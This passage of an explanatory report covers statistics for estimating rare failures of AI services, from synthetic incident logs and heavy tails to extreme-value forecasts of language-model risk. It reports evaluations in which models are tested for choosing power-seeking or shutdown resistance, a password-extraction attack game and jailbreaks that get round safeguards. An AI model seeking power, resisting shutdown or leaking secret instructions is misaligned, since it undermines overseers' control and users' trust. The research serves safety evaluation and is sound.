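independent ones. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect.

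Reusing 20,000 prefixes ten times each produces 200,000 replies. The effective sample size depends on ρ, the correlation between failures in replies to the same prefix. If failures are unrelated to the prefix, ρ is 0 and the sample is equivalent to 200,000 independent replies. At ρ = 0.1 it is equivalent to about 105,000, and at ρ = 0.5 to about 36,000. If each prefix either always or never causes a failure, ρ is 1 and the repeats add no information, so the effective sample size is 20,000.

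The loss can be large in practice. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a maths test whose problems are variants of a limited set of templates. A model's score on 100 problems varied by 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ρ at about 0.74, the 100 problems from ten templates gave as much information as about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals, which assume independent problems, contained the true score only about half the time.

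The effect was milder on a coding test, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions.

Qiu also found that the plain formula can be quite inaccurate. On the maths test, it predicted that using ten templates instead of 100 would make the error 2.8 times as large, but the error was actually 3.5 times as large. The 100-template samples included much of a small pool, so their results varied less than the formula assumes. Correcting for the size of the pool removed nearly all the discrepancy. The formula also needs a value of ρ from other data, such as earlier results on similar prompts, because a sample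 with only two or three sources can't show how much sources differ.

The error bars that Williams and colleagues drew on their failure rates from deployment simulation treat every reply as independent. They would be too narrow if the flagged replies came disproportionately from a few users or kinds of request. Some of the error bars are already wide. For example, the forecast for extremist content from GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000 replies, which means roughly two flagged replies in a sample of about 200,000, with a sampling error of around 70%.

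Clustering within a synthetic log has a similar effect. In the 2.5-incident example, v = 0.4 doubles the variance of the yearly count, so 10,000 clustered years estimate the average number of incidents only as precisely as 5,000 Poisson years. The √(T/N) formula for bad years doesn't need this correction, because each simulated year counts once, as good or bad, and the years are independent.

### When to stop

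The formulas give a first value for N, which the operator can check by rerunning the generator with new seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random draws, so a new seed gives a new log. The spread of the estimates from 20 runs of equal length directly measures the sampling error of one run, including the effect of any clustering that the formulas missed. Pooling the 20 runs makes the estimate about 4.5 times more precise than a single run. Zhang suggests this for insurers whose software can't handle more than 100,000 trials at once.

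Each run must use a new seed to resample every layer, including the prefixes. If all 20 runs reuse the same prefixes, their estimates will be closer to one another than to the true rate. The operator should also fix the number of runs in advance, because rerunning until the answer looks acceptable biases the estimate.

A useful report gives the estimate, its error bar and the count behind it, for example "0.40% a year, 95% interval 0.28% to 0.52%, from 40 bad years in 10,000". The count shows at a glance how much the estimate depends on luck.

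How small the sampling error should be depends on the fitting error, which extra simulated years don't reduce. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so once the sampling error is a third of the fitting error, removing it completely would shrink the total by only about 5%. Kaczmarska and colleagues' flood model had a standard error of 1.1% for the average loss across the UK, and they similarly thought that adding years to reduce it would arguably be "spurious accuracy", given everything else that was uncertain.

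For the service with five logged incidents, the fitting error in the yearly average alone is about 45%, or 1/√5. Reducing the simulation error to a third of that, 15%, takes about 160,000 simulated years for a 1-in-3,600-year event. The operator could manage with fewer, because the fitting error in the chance of a ten-incident year is even larger. An event model can simulate 160,000 years almost immediately. If each year takes too much computation for that, importance sampling can reach the same precision with fewer years by drawing failures more often than they occur and weighting them down afterwards.

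## Why more simulated years cannot replace real data

A longer simulation gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate implied by the generator's settings, but it doesn't test whether those settings are right. Kaczmarska and colleagues studied sampling error in their flood model because it is the uncertainty modellers can most easily control. For the AI service with five logged incidents, the short record and the choice of probability distribution matter far more than sampling error.

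### The five incidents in full

The simplest generator used a rate of 2.5 incidents a year because the log contained five in two years, but other true rates could have produced the same log. The chance of five or more incidents in two years would be 2.5% if the true rate were 0.81 a year, and the chance of five or fewer would also be 2.5% if it were 5.8 a year. These two rates are the ends of the standard 95% interval for a Poisson rate, so the log narrows the true rate only to a sevenfold range.

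| True incidents per year | Chance of ten or more in a year | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.0000016% | 60 million years |
| 1.5 | 0.0004% | 240,000 years |
| 2.5 | 0.028% | 3,600 years |
| 4 | 0.81% | 120 years |
| 5.8 | 7.3% | 14 years |

The chance of a bad year changes more than four-million-fold across the interval. Ten incidents is so far above the average that, for rates near 2.5, its probability grows with roughly the eighth power of the rate, so a rate 10% higher doubles it. With one more incident in the log, the same method would have given a return period of about 900 years, and with one fewer, 21,500 years.

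A million simulated years at 2.5 incidents a year would contain about 277 bad years, so the operator could report, with 95% confidence, a return period between 3,200 and 4,100 years. That interval is correct for the generator, but it would badly mislead anyone who applied it to the service.

### Two loops

The remedy is to vary the simulated failure rate as much as the record allows. An outer loop draws a rate that fits the record, and an inner loop simulates years at that rate. The program repeats this thousands of times, drawing a new rate each time.

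The outer loop needs a weight for every possible rate. Bayes' rule supplies one by multiplying a prior, which is the weight each rate had before anyone saw the log, by the probability that the rate would produce that log. A common choice when little else is known is the Jeffreys prior, which for a Poisson rate λ is proportional to λ^(−1/2). The probability of five incidents in two years is proportional to λ^5 × e^(−2λ). The product is

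λ^4.5 × e^(−2λ),

which is a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.75 incidents a year.

The operator can keep the results for each drawn rate separate or pool them. Keeping them separate shows how much uncertainty remains given the record. The middle 95% of the drawn rates lie between 0.95 and 5.5 incidents a year, and the return periods they imply for a year with ten or more incidents run from 14 million years down to 19, with a median of about 2,800. Pooling all the simulated years gives a 0.60% chance, or about 1 in 170, of ten or more incidents next year. This is more than 20 times the chance at a fixed rate of 2.5 a year.

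The pooled yearly counts have the same negative binomial form as clustered incidents, with a mean of 2.75 and v of about 0.18. But when incidents cluster, bad years and quiet years alternate, whereas here the service has one fixed, unknown rate. If that rate is high, it is high every year, so an operator planning for several years should draw one rate and keep it for the whole period.

Earthquake researchers have a version of the outer loop that needs no formula. *Joint solution of seismicity parameters for seismic source zones through simulation* (Musson, 2004) estimates three numbers for a region: how often earthquakes occur, how quickly they become rarer as magnitude rises, and the largest magnitude possible. Its program picks all three at random and generates a synthetic catalogue as long as the real one, leaving out the small earthquakes that people in earlier centuries would not have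 recorded. The program keeps the three numbers if the synthetic catalogue resembles the real one, and otherwise discards them and tries again.

Musson's worked example had 17 recorded earthquakes, and a synthetic catalogue passed if its counts in each magnitude band were off by no more than 15% in total. The 5,000 passes came from 198 different combinations. The most successful produced only 2.8% of the passes, so choosing it alone would have ignored nearly everything else that fitted the record. The method also gives some warning of model error, because if millions of tries produce hardly any matches, the formula itself is probably wrong for that region.

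The same procedure works for the AI service. The program draws a rate evenly between 0 and 10, simulates two years, and keeps the rate if exactly five incidents occur, which happens about one time in twenty. Averaged over the kept rates, the chance of ten or more incidents in a year is about 1 in 120. This is higher than the 1 in 170 from the Jeffreys prior because drawing rates evenly is also a prior, and it favours high rates more. Another standard prior, proportional to 1/λ, gives about 1 in 250. With only five incidents, the choice of prior can change the answer by a factor of two.

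### Why averaging raises the estimate

Suppose the operator knew that the true rate was either 1.5 or 3.5 incidents a year, with equal odds. The average is still 2.5. The chance of ten or more incidents in a year is 1 in 240,000 at the lower rate and 1 in 300 at the higher one, so the overall chance is about 1 in 600. Putting the average rate into the formula would give 1 in 3,600.

The chance of ten or more incidents rises increasingly steeply with the rate until the rate reaches nine a year. Below that point, a true rate above the estimate adds more risk than a true rate equally far below it removes. In the two-loop simulation, rates above five a year have only a 4.5% probability, but they produce about 60% of the years with ten or more incidents. The Jeffreys prior also raises the mean rate slightly, from 2.5 to 2.75, but this explains little of the change in the return period. A fixed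 rate of 2.75 would still give a return period of about 1,700 years.

More real data would narrow the range. If the log held 50 incidents in 20 years, the average would still be 2.5 a year, but the 95% interval would shrink to 1.9 to 3.3. The return period would be between 460 and 40,000 years, and the pooled figure would be about 1 in 2,100. Few AI services will stay unchanged long enough to produce such a record.

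The figure of 1 in 170 still depends on incidents being independent and the log being complete. If incidents cluster strongly, a year with ten or more could occur once every 29 years on average, even if the operator knew the average rate exactly. If monitoring caught only half of all incidents, the true rate would be nearer five a year, and a year with ten or more would be a 1-in-31 event. The figure also doesn't account for kinds of incident that haven't happened yet, or for changes to the service.

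### Two curves that agree until the tail

The same problem is worse for severity, because the modeller has to choose a type of curve as well as its parameters. Suppose that half of an operator's incidents cost more than $10,000 and a tenth cost more than $100,000. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, can match both figures. So can a log-logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but whose probability falls more slowly at the extremes.

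| Share of incidents costing more | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $3,000 | $3,200 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 25% | $34,000 | $32,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $650,000 | $1.2 million |
| 0.1% | $2.6 million | $14 million |
| 0.01% | $8 million | $156 million |

The two curves differ by at most about one percentage point in the share of incidents they put below any given cost. Fifty incidents are too few to choose between them reliably, and at 2.5 a year it would take 20 years to collect that many. Yet their estimates of the cost of a 1-in-10,000 incident differ almost twentyfold. This log-logistic curve has no finite average, so the average cost in a simulation based on it would keep jumping upwards however long the simulation ran.

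A modeller can add the choice of curve to the outer loop, so that each curve generates some of the simulated histories. This is better than picking the curve that happens to fit slightly more closely, but it covers only the curves the modeller thought to include.

### What learned generators lose

The design of a neural network may restrict the tail of the distribution it learns, even though no one chooses a formula for that distribution. Many generators of numerical data, known as normalizing flows, draw random noise from a bell curve and pass it through a learned function. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) proved in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* that if this function is Lipschitz, meaning its slope has an upper limit, light-tailed noise always produces light-tailed output. They call the distribution of X heavy-tailed if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s,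 which means roughly that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

The reason is simple in one dimension. If the slope of the function T never exceeds L, then

|T(z) − T(0)| ≤ L × |z|.

The function can stretch the bell curve but can't give it a heavy tail, because an output more than x away from T(0) requires noise larger than x/L. With L = 10, an output more than 100 units away requires noise more than ten standard deviations from zero, which has a chance of less than one in 10^22.

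Jaini and colleagues then trained a popular flow, Real-NVP, on heavy-tailed data. On their scale of tail heaviness, the data scored 0.81 and the noise 0.15. The trained model's output also scored 0.15.

The theorem is about the extreme end of the tail, so a steep enough function can still fit costs well over the range of the data. It also doesn't cover language models, which choose words from a fixed list. For flows, Jaini and colleagues proposed starting from heavier-tailed noise and learning how heavy it should be, while *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses functions whose slope is unbounded. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) proposes a remedy for a newer family of generators. These methods can produce a heavy tail, but they still have to estimate its heaviness from the few extreme cases in the data, so the fitting error remains.

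Training also makes tail estimates somewhat unstable, so they can change from one saved version of the same model to the next. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) combines samples from several versions, which can reduce this instability, but every version has learned from the same data.

Simulated data can also omit rare categories. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026) compared artificial patient records from different generators with real hospital data, in which the most common diagnosis codes were about 100,000 times as frequent as the rarest. None of the generators reproduced the full range of rare codes. Two that write records piece by piece, as a language model writes text, matched the common codes well but left out many rare ones. A generator of AI incidents with the same flaw could produce realistic logs of common incidents while omitting the rare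 failures the operator most wanted to count.

Simulated users can also change the mix of failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed customer-service conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer was the main source of failure in 62.2% of the conversations with people, while the AI agent was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers. Even if the two failure rates had matched, the simulation would have been misleading about why conversations failed.

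### Training on synthetic logs

Reusing synthetic logs as training data makes the loss of rare events worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that when each model learns from the output of the one before it, rare events disappear first. In a sample of M items, an event with a probability below 1/M appears less than once on average. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and so do all later models in the chain.

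Suppose a log of 1,000 incidents contains one incident of a particular kind. A synthetic log of the same length, sampled using the frequencies in the original log, has a 37% chance of omitting that kind. If the operator fits a new generator to each synthetic log in turn, the chance that this kind has disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds. Much longer synthetic logs would slow the loss, but they would still provide no information about this kind of incident beyond the one real example.

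Shumailov and colleagues also repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by earlier versions. Later versions produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also produced some text that the original would never have generated, so the process both removed real rare cases and added false ones. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

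Critics objected that models are not usually trained this way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers, and argued that the most alarming results came from experiments that threw away the real data after every round. In practice, new synthetic data are added to the old real data, so average performance need not keep getting worse. But Schaeffer and colleagues still expected models to lose some real rare cases, and thought it unclear how many or how quickly. They calculated that a simple model of the whole web would take trillions of rounds to lose all variety, but a single rare incident can disappear in one round.

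Later work supports both sides of this argument. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that other models can still collapse severely. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites evidence that even a small share of synthetic data can do harm, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. An operator can avoid most of the problem by labelling synthetic conversations and fitting each new generator to the real log.

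### A weather model that had never seen a strong storm

Weather models can be used to directly test whether a learned generator can produce something worse than anything in its data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample with very low air pressure in the tropics, which took out nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For another, they removed an equal number of samples at random but kept the strong cyclones.

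They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The version trained with random removals forecast them fairly well, with some underestimation. The version trained without strong cyclones failed. It tended to stop strengthening a storm near the limit of its training data, and when a forecast began with a storm already beyond that limit, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its output contained no warning of the error. Both versions were about equally accurate for ordinary weather, so checking average accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

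However, the model could apply what it had learned in one region to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific from the training data, the model still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones in the other ocean. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help it, probably because different physical processes drive them.

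The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 fits the same pattern. Rainfall around the city averaged 60 mm over 12 hours, while the highest figure for that area in the models' training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three AI models predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The third also predicted a storm, but with less than 33 mm of rain. The paper's analysis suggests that the successful models had learned from similar storms of equal or greater strength elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. It found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker storms.

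AI forecasts of cyclones have since improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 cyclones and found that the ones in operational use improved on conventional forecasts in several respects. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that predicts cyclone intensity better than specialised regional models. Its developers trained it on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data, so its success supports the case for collecting more real examples of rare events.

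An AI operator might be able to use severe failures in one product or language to help build a generator for another, provided the failures have the same cause in both. A log containing only mild failures is much weaker evidence about severe ones. Estimating the rate of severe failures from a continuous risk score requires an explicit assumption about how the tail of the score's distribution continues beyond the observed values.

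### Banks and the 1-in-1,000-year loss

Banks once used short records to set capital for operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and similar trouble. Under the advanced measurement approaches, they could calculate this capital with their own models. The Basel Committee's international banking standard *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) required a measure comparable to the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year, a 1-in-1,000-year loss. But the minimum requirement for data was five years of a bank's own losses, or three when it first adopted the approach.

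*Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) explains that the most widely used method was an event model. A bank sorted its losses into as many as 56 groups, by line of business and type of event. It then fitted models to the frequency and size of losses in each group to estimate the distribution of next year's total.

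When a few huge losses dominate, a standard approximation estimates the 1-in-1,000-year total from the size of a single loss. For a bank with 200 losses a year, that is the 1-in-200,000 loss, but the bank records only 1,000 losses in five years. The 1-in-200,000 loss would be $28 million under the lognormal curve in the table above and $3.6 billion under the log-logistic curve. A thousand losses would probably be enough to rule out one of those two curves, but other pairs of curves could both fit the recorded losses and still give very different estimates.

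The Basel Committee warned in its rules that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable when the tail was heavy and losses were few. Banks therefore also had to use data from other firms, scenarios written by experts, and information about their own controls. Each bank could largely decide how to weigh these sources, and the trade press article *AMA diversity surprises experts* reported almost no consensus among firms.

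In March 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) proposed to abolish the approach. It said that modelling operational risk for this purpose was unduly complex, that the results varied too much between banks, and that some banks held too little capital. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) added that the lack of comparability had reduced confidence in banks' capital ratios. The proposed replacement was a fixed formula based on a bank's volume of business and, for larger banks, its average past losses. The Committee completed its reforms in December 2017, and Better Regulation's *OPE30 Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2020) says the old rules would stop applying at the end of 2022.

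Some bankers argued that the formula was worse. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, who worked at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, calculated in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) how much required capital would differ between two banks of similar size, one with the mildest possible loss profile and one with the most severe. The difference would be at most 50% under the formula, but more than thirtyfold under a fitted model. Depending on the bank, the capital required by the formula covered anything from a 1-in-100-year loss to a 1-in-a-million-year loss.

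They supported this with a simulation much like the two loops. For each of 134 sets of true parameters, they generated 100 ten-year loss records, refitted the model to each, and calculated the capital it implied. The fitted model's figures varied less than the formula's. But because the simulated losses and the refitted model were both lognormal, the test included fitting error and excluded model error, which could explain much of the disagreement between banks that used different models.

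Peters and colleagues also found that the formula could be unstable. In their simulations, a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next by chance, with no change in its business or true risk. They accepted that the banks' own models had been hard to compare, and recommended standardising rather than abolishing them. Standardising would have made the figures comparable, but if the standard model had the wrong tail, every bank's figure would have been wrong in the same direction.

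## Extrapolating from near-failures

A test without failures can still show how close the system came to failing. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some request once in 10,000 tries, a single reply will almost always be safe, but that request is riskier than one the chatbot always refuses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that deployment simulation loses resolution as failures become rarer, because it counts only actual failures. Jones and colleagues instead measure near-failures and extrapolate from the worst of them to the far larger number of queries a deployed model will receive.

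### From ten scores to a forecast

For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The direct way is to sample many replies to the same query and count how many show it. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, a single pass through the model gives its probability without sampling.

They then convert p to a risk score:

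ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 10% a score of −0.83 and 90% a score of 2.25. The score has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never produce a probability above 100%. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Score m test queries and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Estimate the share S of all queries that are at least as risky as each of the ten. For the i-th highest score, this is i/(m + 1).
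3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
4. A deployment of n queries should contain about one query from the riskiest 1/n, so set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose a developer tests 999 prompts and fits the line ln S = −4ψ − 12.45 to their scores. In this example the scores lie exactly on the line, unlike real scores.

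| Share of prompts at least this risky | Score | Chance of a bad reply | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.96 | 0.08% | Tenth-highest test score |
| 1 in 200 | −1.79 | 0.25% | Fifth-highest |
| 1 in 500 | −1.56 | 0.86% | Second-highest |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.39 | 1.8% | Highest |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.81 | 11% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.24 | 28% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.34 | 49% | Forecast |

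The worst of a million prompts is expected to produce a bad reply about half the time, although the worst test prompt did so less than 2% of the time. Sampling one reply to each of the ten riskiest test prompts would have had only a 4% chance of producing a bad one, so an ordinary test would probably have found no failures.

The fitted line also gives a failure rate. Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing a risk for each query, using the fitted line for the riskiest 1/m of queries and the measured scores for the rest. This procedure is a small generator of synthetic logs. In the example, the riskiest thousandth of prompts would cause about 53 failures in a million replies. The rule of three, applied to 999 clean replies, gives only an upper bound of about 3,000 total failures per million.

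The slope estimated from ten scores is uncertain by about a third. If the slope were −3 and the line passed through the same top score, the forecast for the worst of a million prompts would be 67%, and the forecast number of failures would rise from 53 to 71. With a slope of −5, the forecasts would be 37% and 43 failures. The failure count changes less because it depends on many moderately risky prompts as well as the very worst.

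### Why a straight line

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima. Its central theorem is that if the highest value in a growing sample, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution, that distribution must be one of three types. One applies to heavy tails, another to tails with a finite end point, and the third, the Gumbel distribution, to many tails in between.

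For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of values above x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

When x is large, the inner term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for tiny ε, S(x) is then close to that inner term, and

ln S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β.

This is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The far tail of the scores is also close to a line if their maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, even if the scores themselves don't.

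The theorem doesn't establish which of the three distributions applies to a language model's risk scores. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of AI training, in which the logarithm of a model's average error falls in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of computing power. They expect a similar line here because searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a fairly loose reason to try the method. Even a Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a straight line at the depths a test can reach. The maxima of a bell curve approach a Gumbel distribution, for example, but its tail still bends at those depths. The case for the line therefore rests mainly on experiments.

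### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a language model write 100,000 queries on each. They measured the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how high this probability would be for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

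The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average miss across all settings was still about fiftyfold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very inaccurate. Most of the probabilities were tiny because a model rarely produces one exact sentence.

For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and extrapolated from it. The bell curve's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. The gap was wider when they forecast the share of queries above a given risk. With 1,000 test queries, the line was off by a factor of about six on average and the bell curve by a factor of about 10,000. More data made the bell curve's forecasts worse, probably because nearly all of the extra queries were ordinary ones with little bearing on the tail.

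They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful sentence in deployments of up to 500,000 queries, which they simulated by resampling the 100,000 queries. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average factor of about 20 using the line and more than 300 using the bell curve. The chance of at least one failure could be high even when no single query was very risky.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked each reply for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. When no test query succeeded more than half the time but a deployment query did, the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

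The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. The method's forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve forecast. But the two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of questions. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

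Measuring the scores can take a lot of compute. In the worked example, measuring a 0.08% risk would take thousands of replies, and generating 10,000 replies to each of the 999 prompts would mean about ten million in total. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries early if they clearly won't reach the top ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own more precise estimates as inputs, but it estimates the chance of a particular output across random prompts, while the forecast needs the chance for each prompt separately.

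All these experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* did too. It applied extreme value theory to 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using a random 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%. Each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request would have had some in both parts. A real deployment can contain requests unlike anything in the test.

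### Three ways the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the forecast's errors come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for suitably smooth tails,

forecast − actual worst score = noise + curvature − missing kind.

The noise comes from the finite test set and would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. With ten scores, it usually pushes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 999 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but on average its position in the tail is deeper than that. Plotting it too shallow makes the forecast rise too fast. The least-squares fit also pushes the forecast up, because it treats the scores as exact and their rarity as uncertain, when the reverse is closer to the truth.

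The resulting bias grows as the forecast extrapolates further. If the tail is straight, a forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test matches, on average, the worst score in a deployment 4.6 times larger than the one being forecast. For a thousandfold extrapolation, as in the worked example, the factor is about 9.6. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' results in one application, where forecasts tended to be slightly high, and more so at longer range.

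An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* called over-prediction the safety-favourable direction. The later version argues that over-prediction is an unreliable safety margin because its size depends on the method's settings and the shape of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the average bias when the tail is straight, but most of the scatter remains.

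Curvature can make the forecast too high, if risk rises more slowly than the line as queries get rarer, or too low, if it rises faster. The direction is hard to know in advance. Schwarzer and Niekum scored real prompts by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and forecast to deployments ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. They suspect that some natural scores have a ceiling and that the line continues above it, but they couldn't confirm this with their checks.

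The last term matters most for safety, because it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an unusual kind, such as a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), that succeeds 90% of the time. If this kind makes up a share ε of traffic, the chance that m test prompts miss it while n deployment prompts include it is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

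With 999 test prompts and a million in deployment, this is about 90%. The deployment would then contain around 100 such prompts and 90 failures from them, on top of the 53 forecast from the line. The ten test scores would not reflect these extra failures, because they all come from ordinary prompts. A more flexible curve might describe the ordinary tail better, but it wouldn't predict the extra failures either, because it would be fitted to the same ten scores.

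### Eleven models and real toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 prompts labelled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They used eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and again measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

For all eleven models, forecasts from 44 test prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast fell furthest short, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no easier or harder to forecast. Among the Gemma models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

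This is good evidence that the forecast can be far too low on prompts that real people wrote, but weaker evidence about how large the error would be in practice. The test used only 44 prompts, the results come from one collection, and an offensive first word is a crude proxy for a harmful reply. With thousands of test prompts, most of the scores Schwarzer and Niekum tried on WildChat gave forecasts that were too high on average.

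### Training a model to fail predictably

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Using a new split at every step stops the model from fitting one particular split.

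Adjusting a model to make its failures easier to forecast can make it more likely to fail, because a model that fails on everything is very easy to forecast. In an early version with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising an input's risk score. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

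One of the two main tests was a password game, in which a small language model has a secret password in its instructions and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A typical forecast was off by a factor of more than 50 before training and less than 2 afterwards. Training the model only to leak less often lowered the worst risk about as much, but reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

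In the other test, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps, and only about 0.15% of layouts had many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for a better score did just as well, with a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further correction fitted to past forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and ordinary training's to 26.

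| | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Size of test set | 44 | 96 |
| Size of simulated deployment | 891 | 1,920 |
| Reduction in squared error, new method | about 60 times | 14 times |
| Reduction in squared error, direct risk reduction | under 6 times | 15 times |

Results on real prompts were more modest. In the first attempts with toxic WildChat prompts, the training broke the models, and most of their replies to ordinary questions consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence. A gentler version of the training, which keeps the risk scores close to their original values, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the model still answered normally. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

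Any training against a risk score could also make the score less meaningful. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the password came after the first word. The other two versions, one trained for predictable failures and one trained only to leak less, did not leak it in any of their replies.

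These experiments show that training can make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast, but their conditions were far from those of a commercial chatbot. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the simulated deployments were about 8 to 20 times the size of the test sets, whereas a real deployment could be a million times the size of its test set. The training data also included the rare attacks and trap-filled layouts. Even when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test and deployment prompts from different families, the model had trained on examples of both, so the experiments did not test kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

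### Why a longer synthetic log doesn't fill the gap

An operator with 999 real prompts might fit a generator to them, produce a million synthetic prompts and extrapolate from those. The larger log contains many more high scores, so the operator can fit the line to hundreds of them and reduce the noise. But if the real prompts include no example of the 1-in-10,000 jailbreak, the generator has nothing to learn it from, and the forecast would still leave out the 90 failures.

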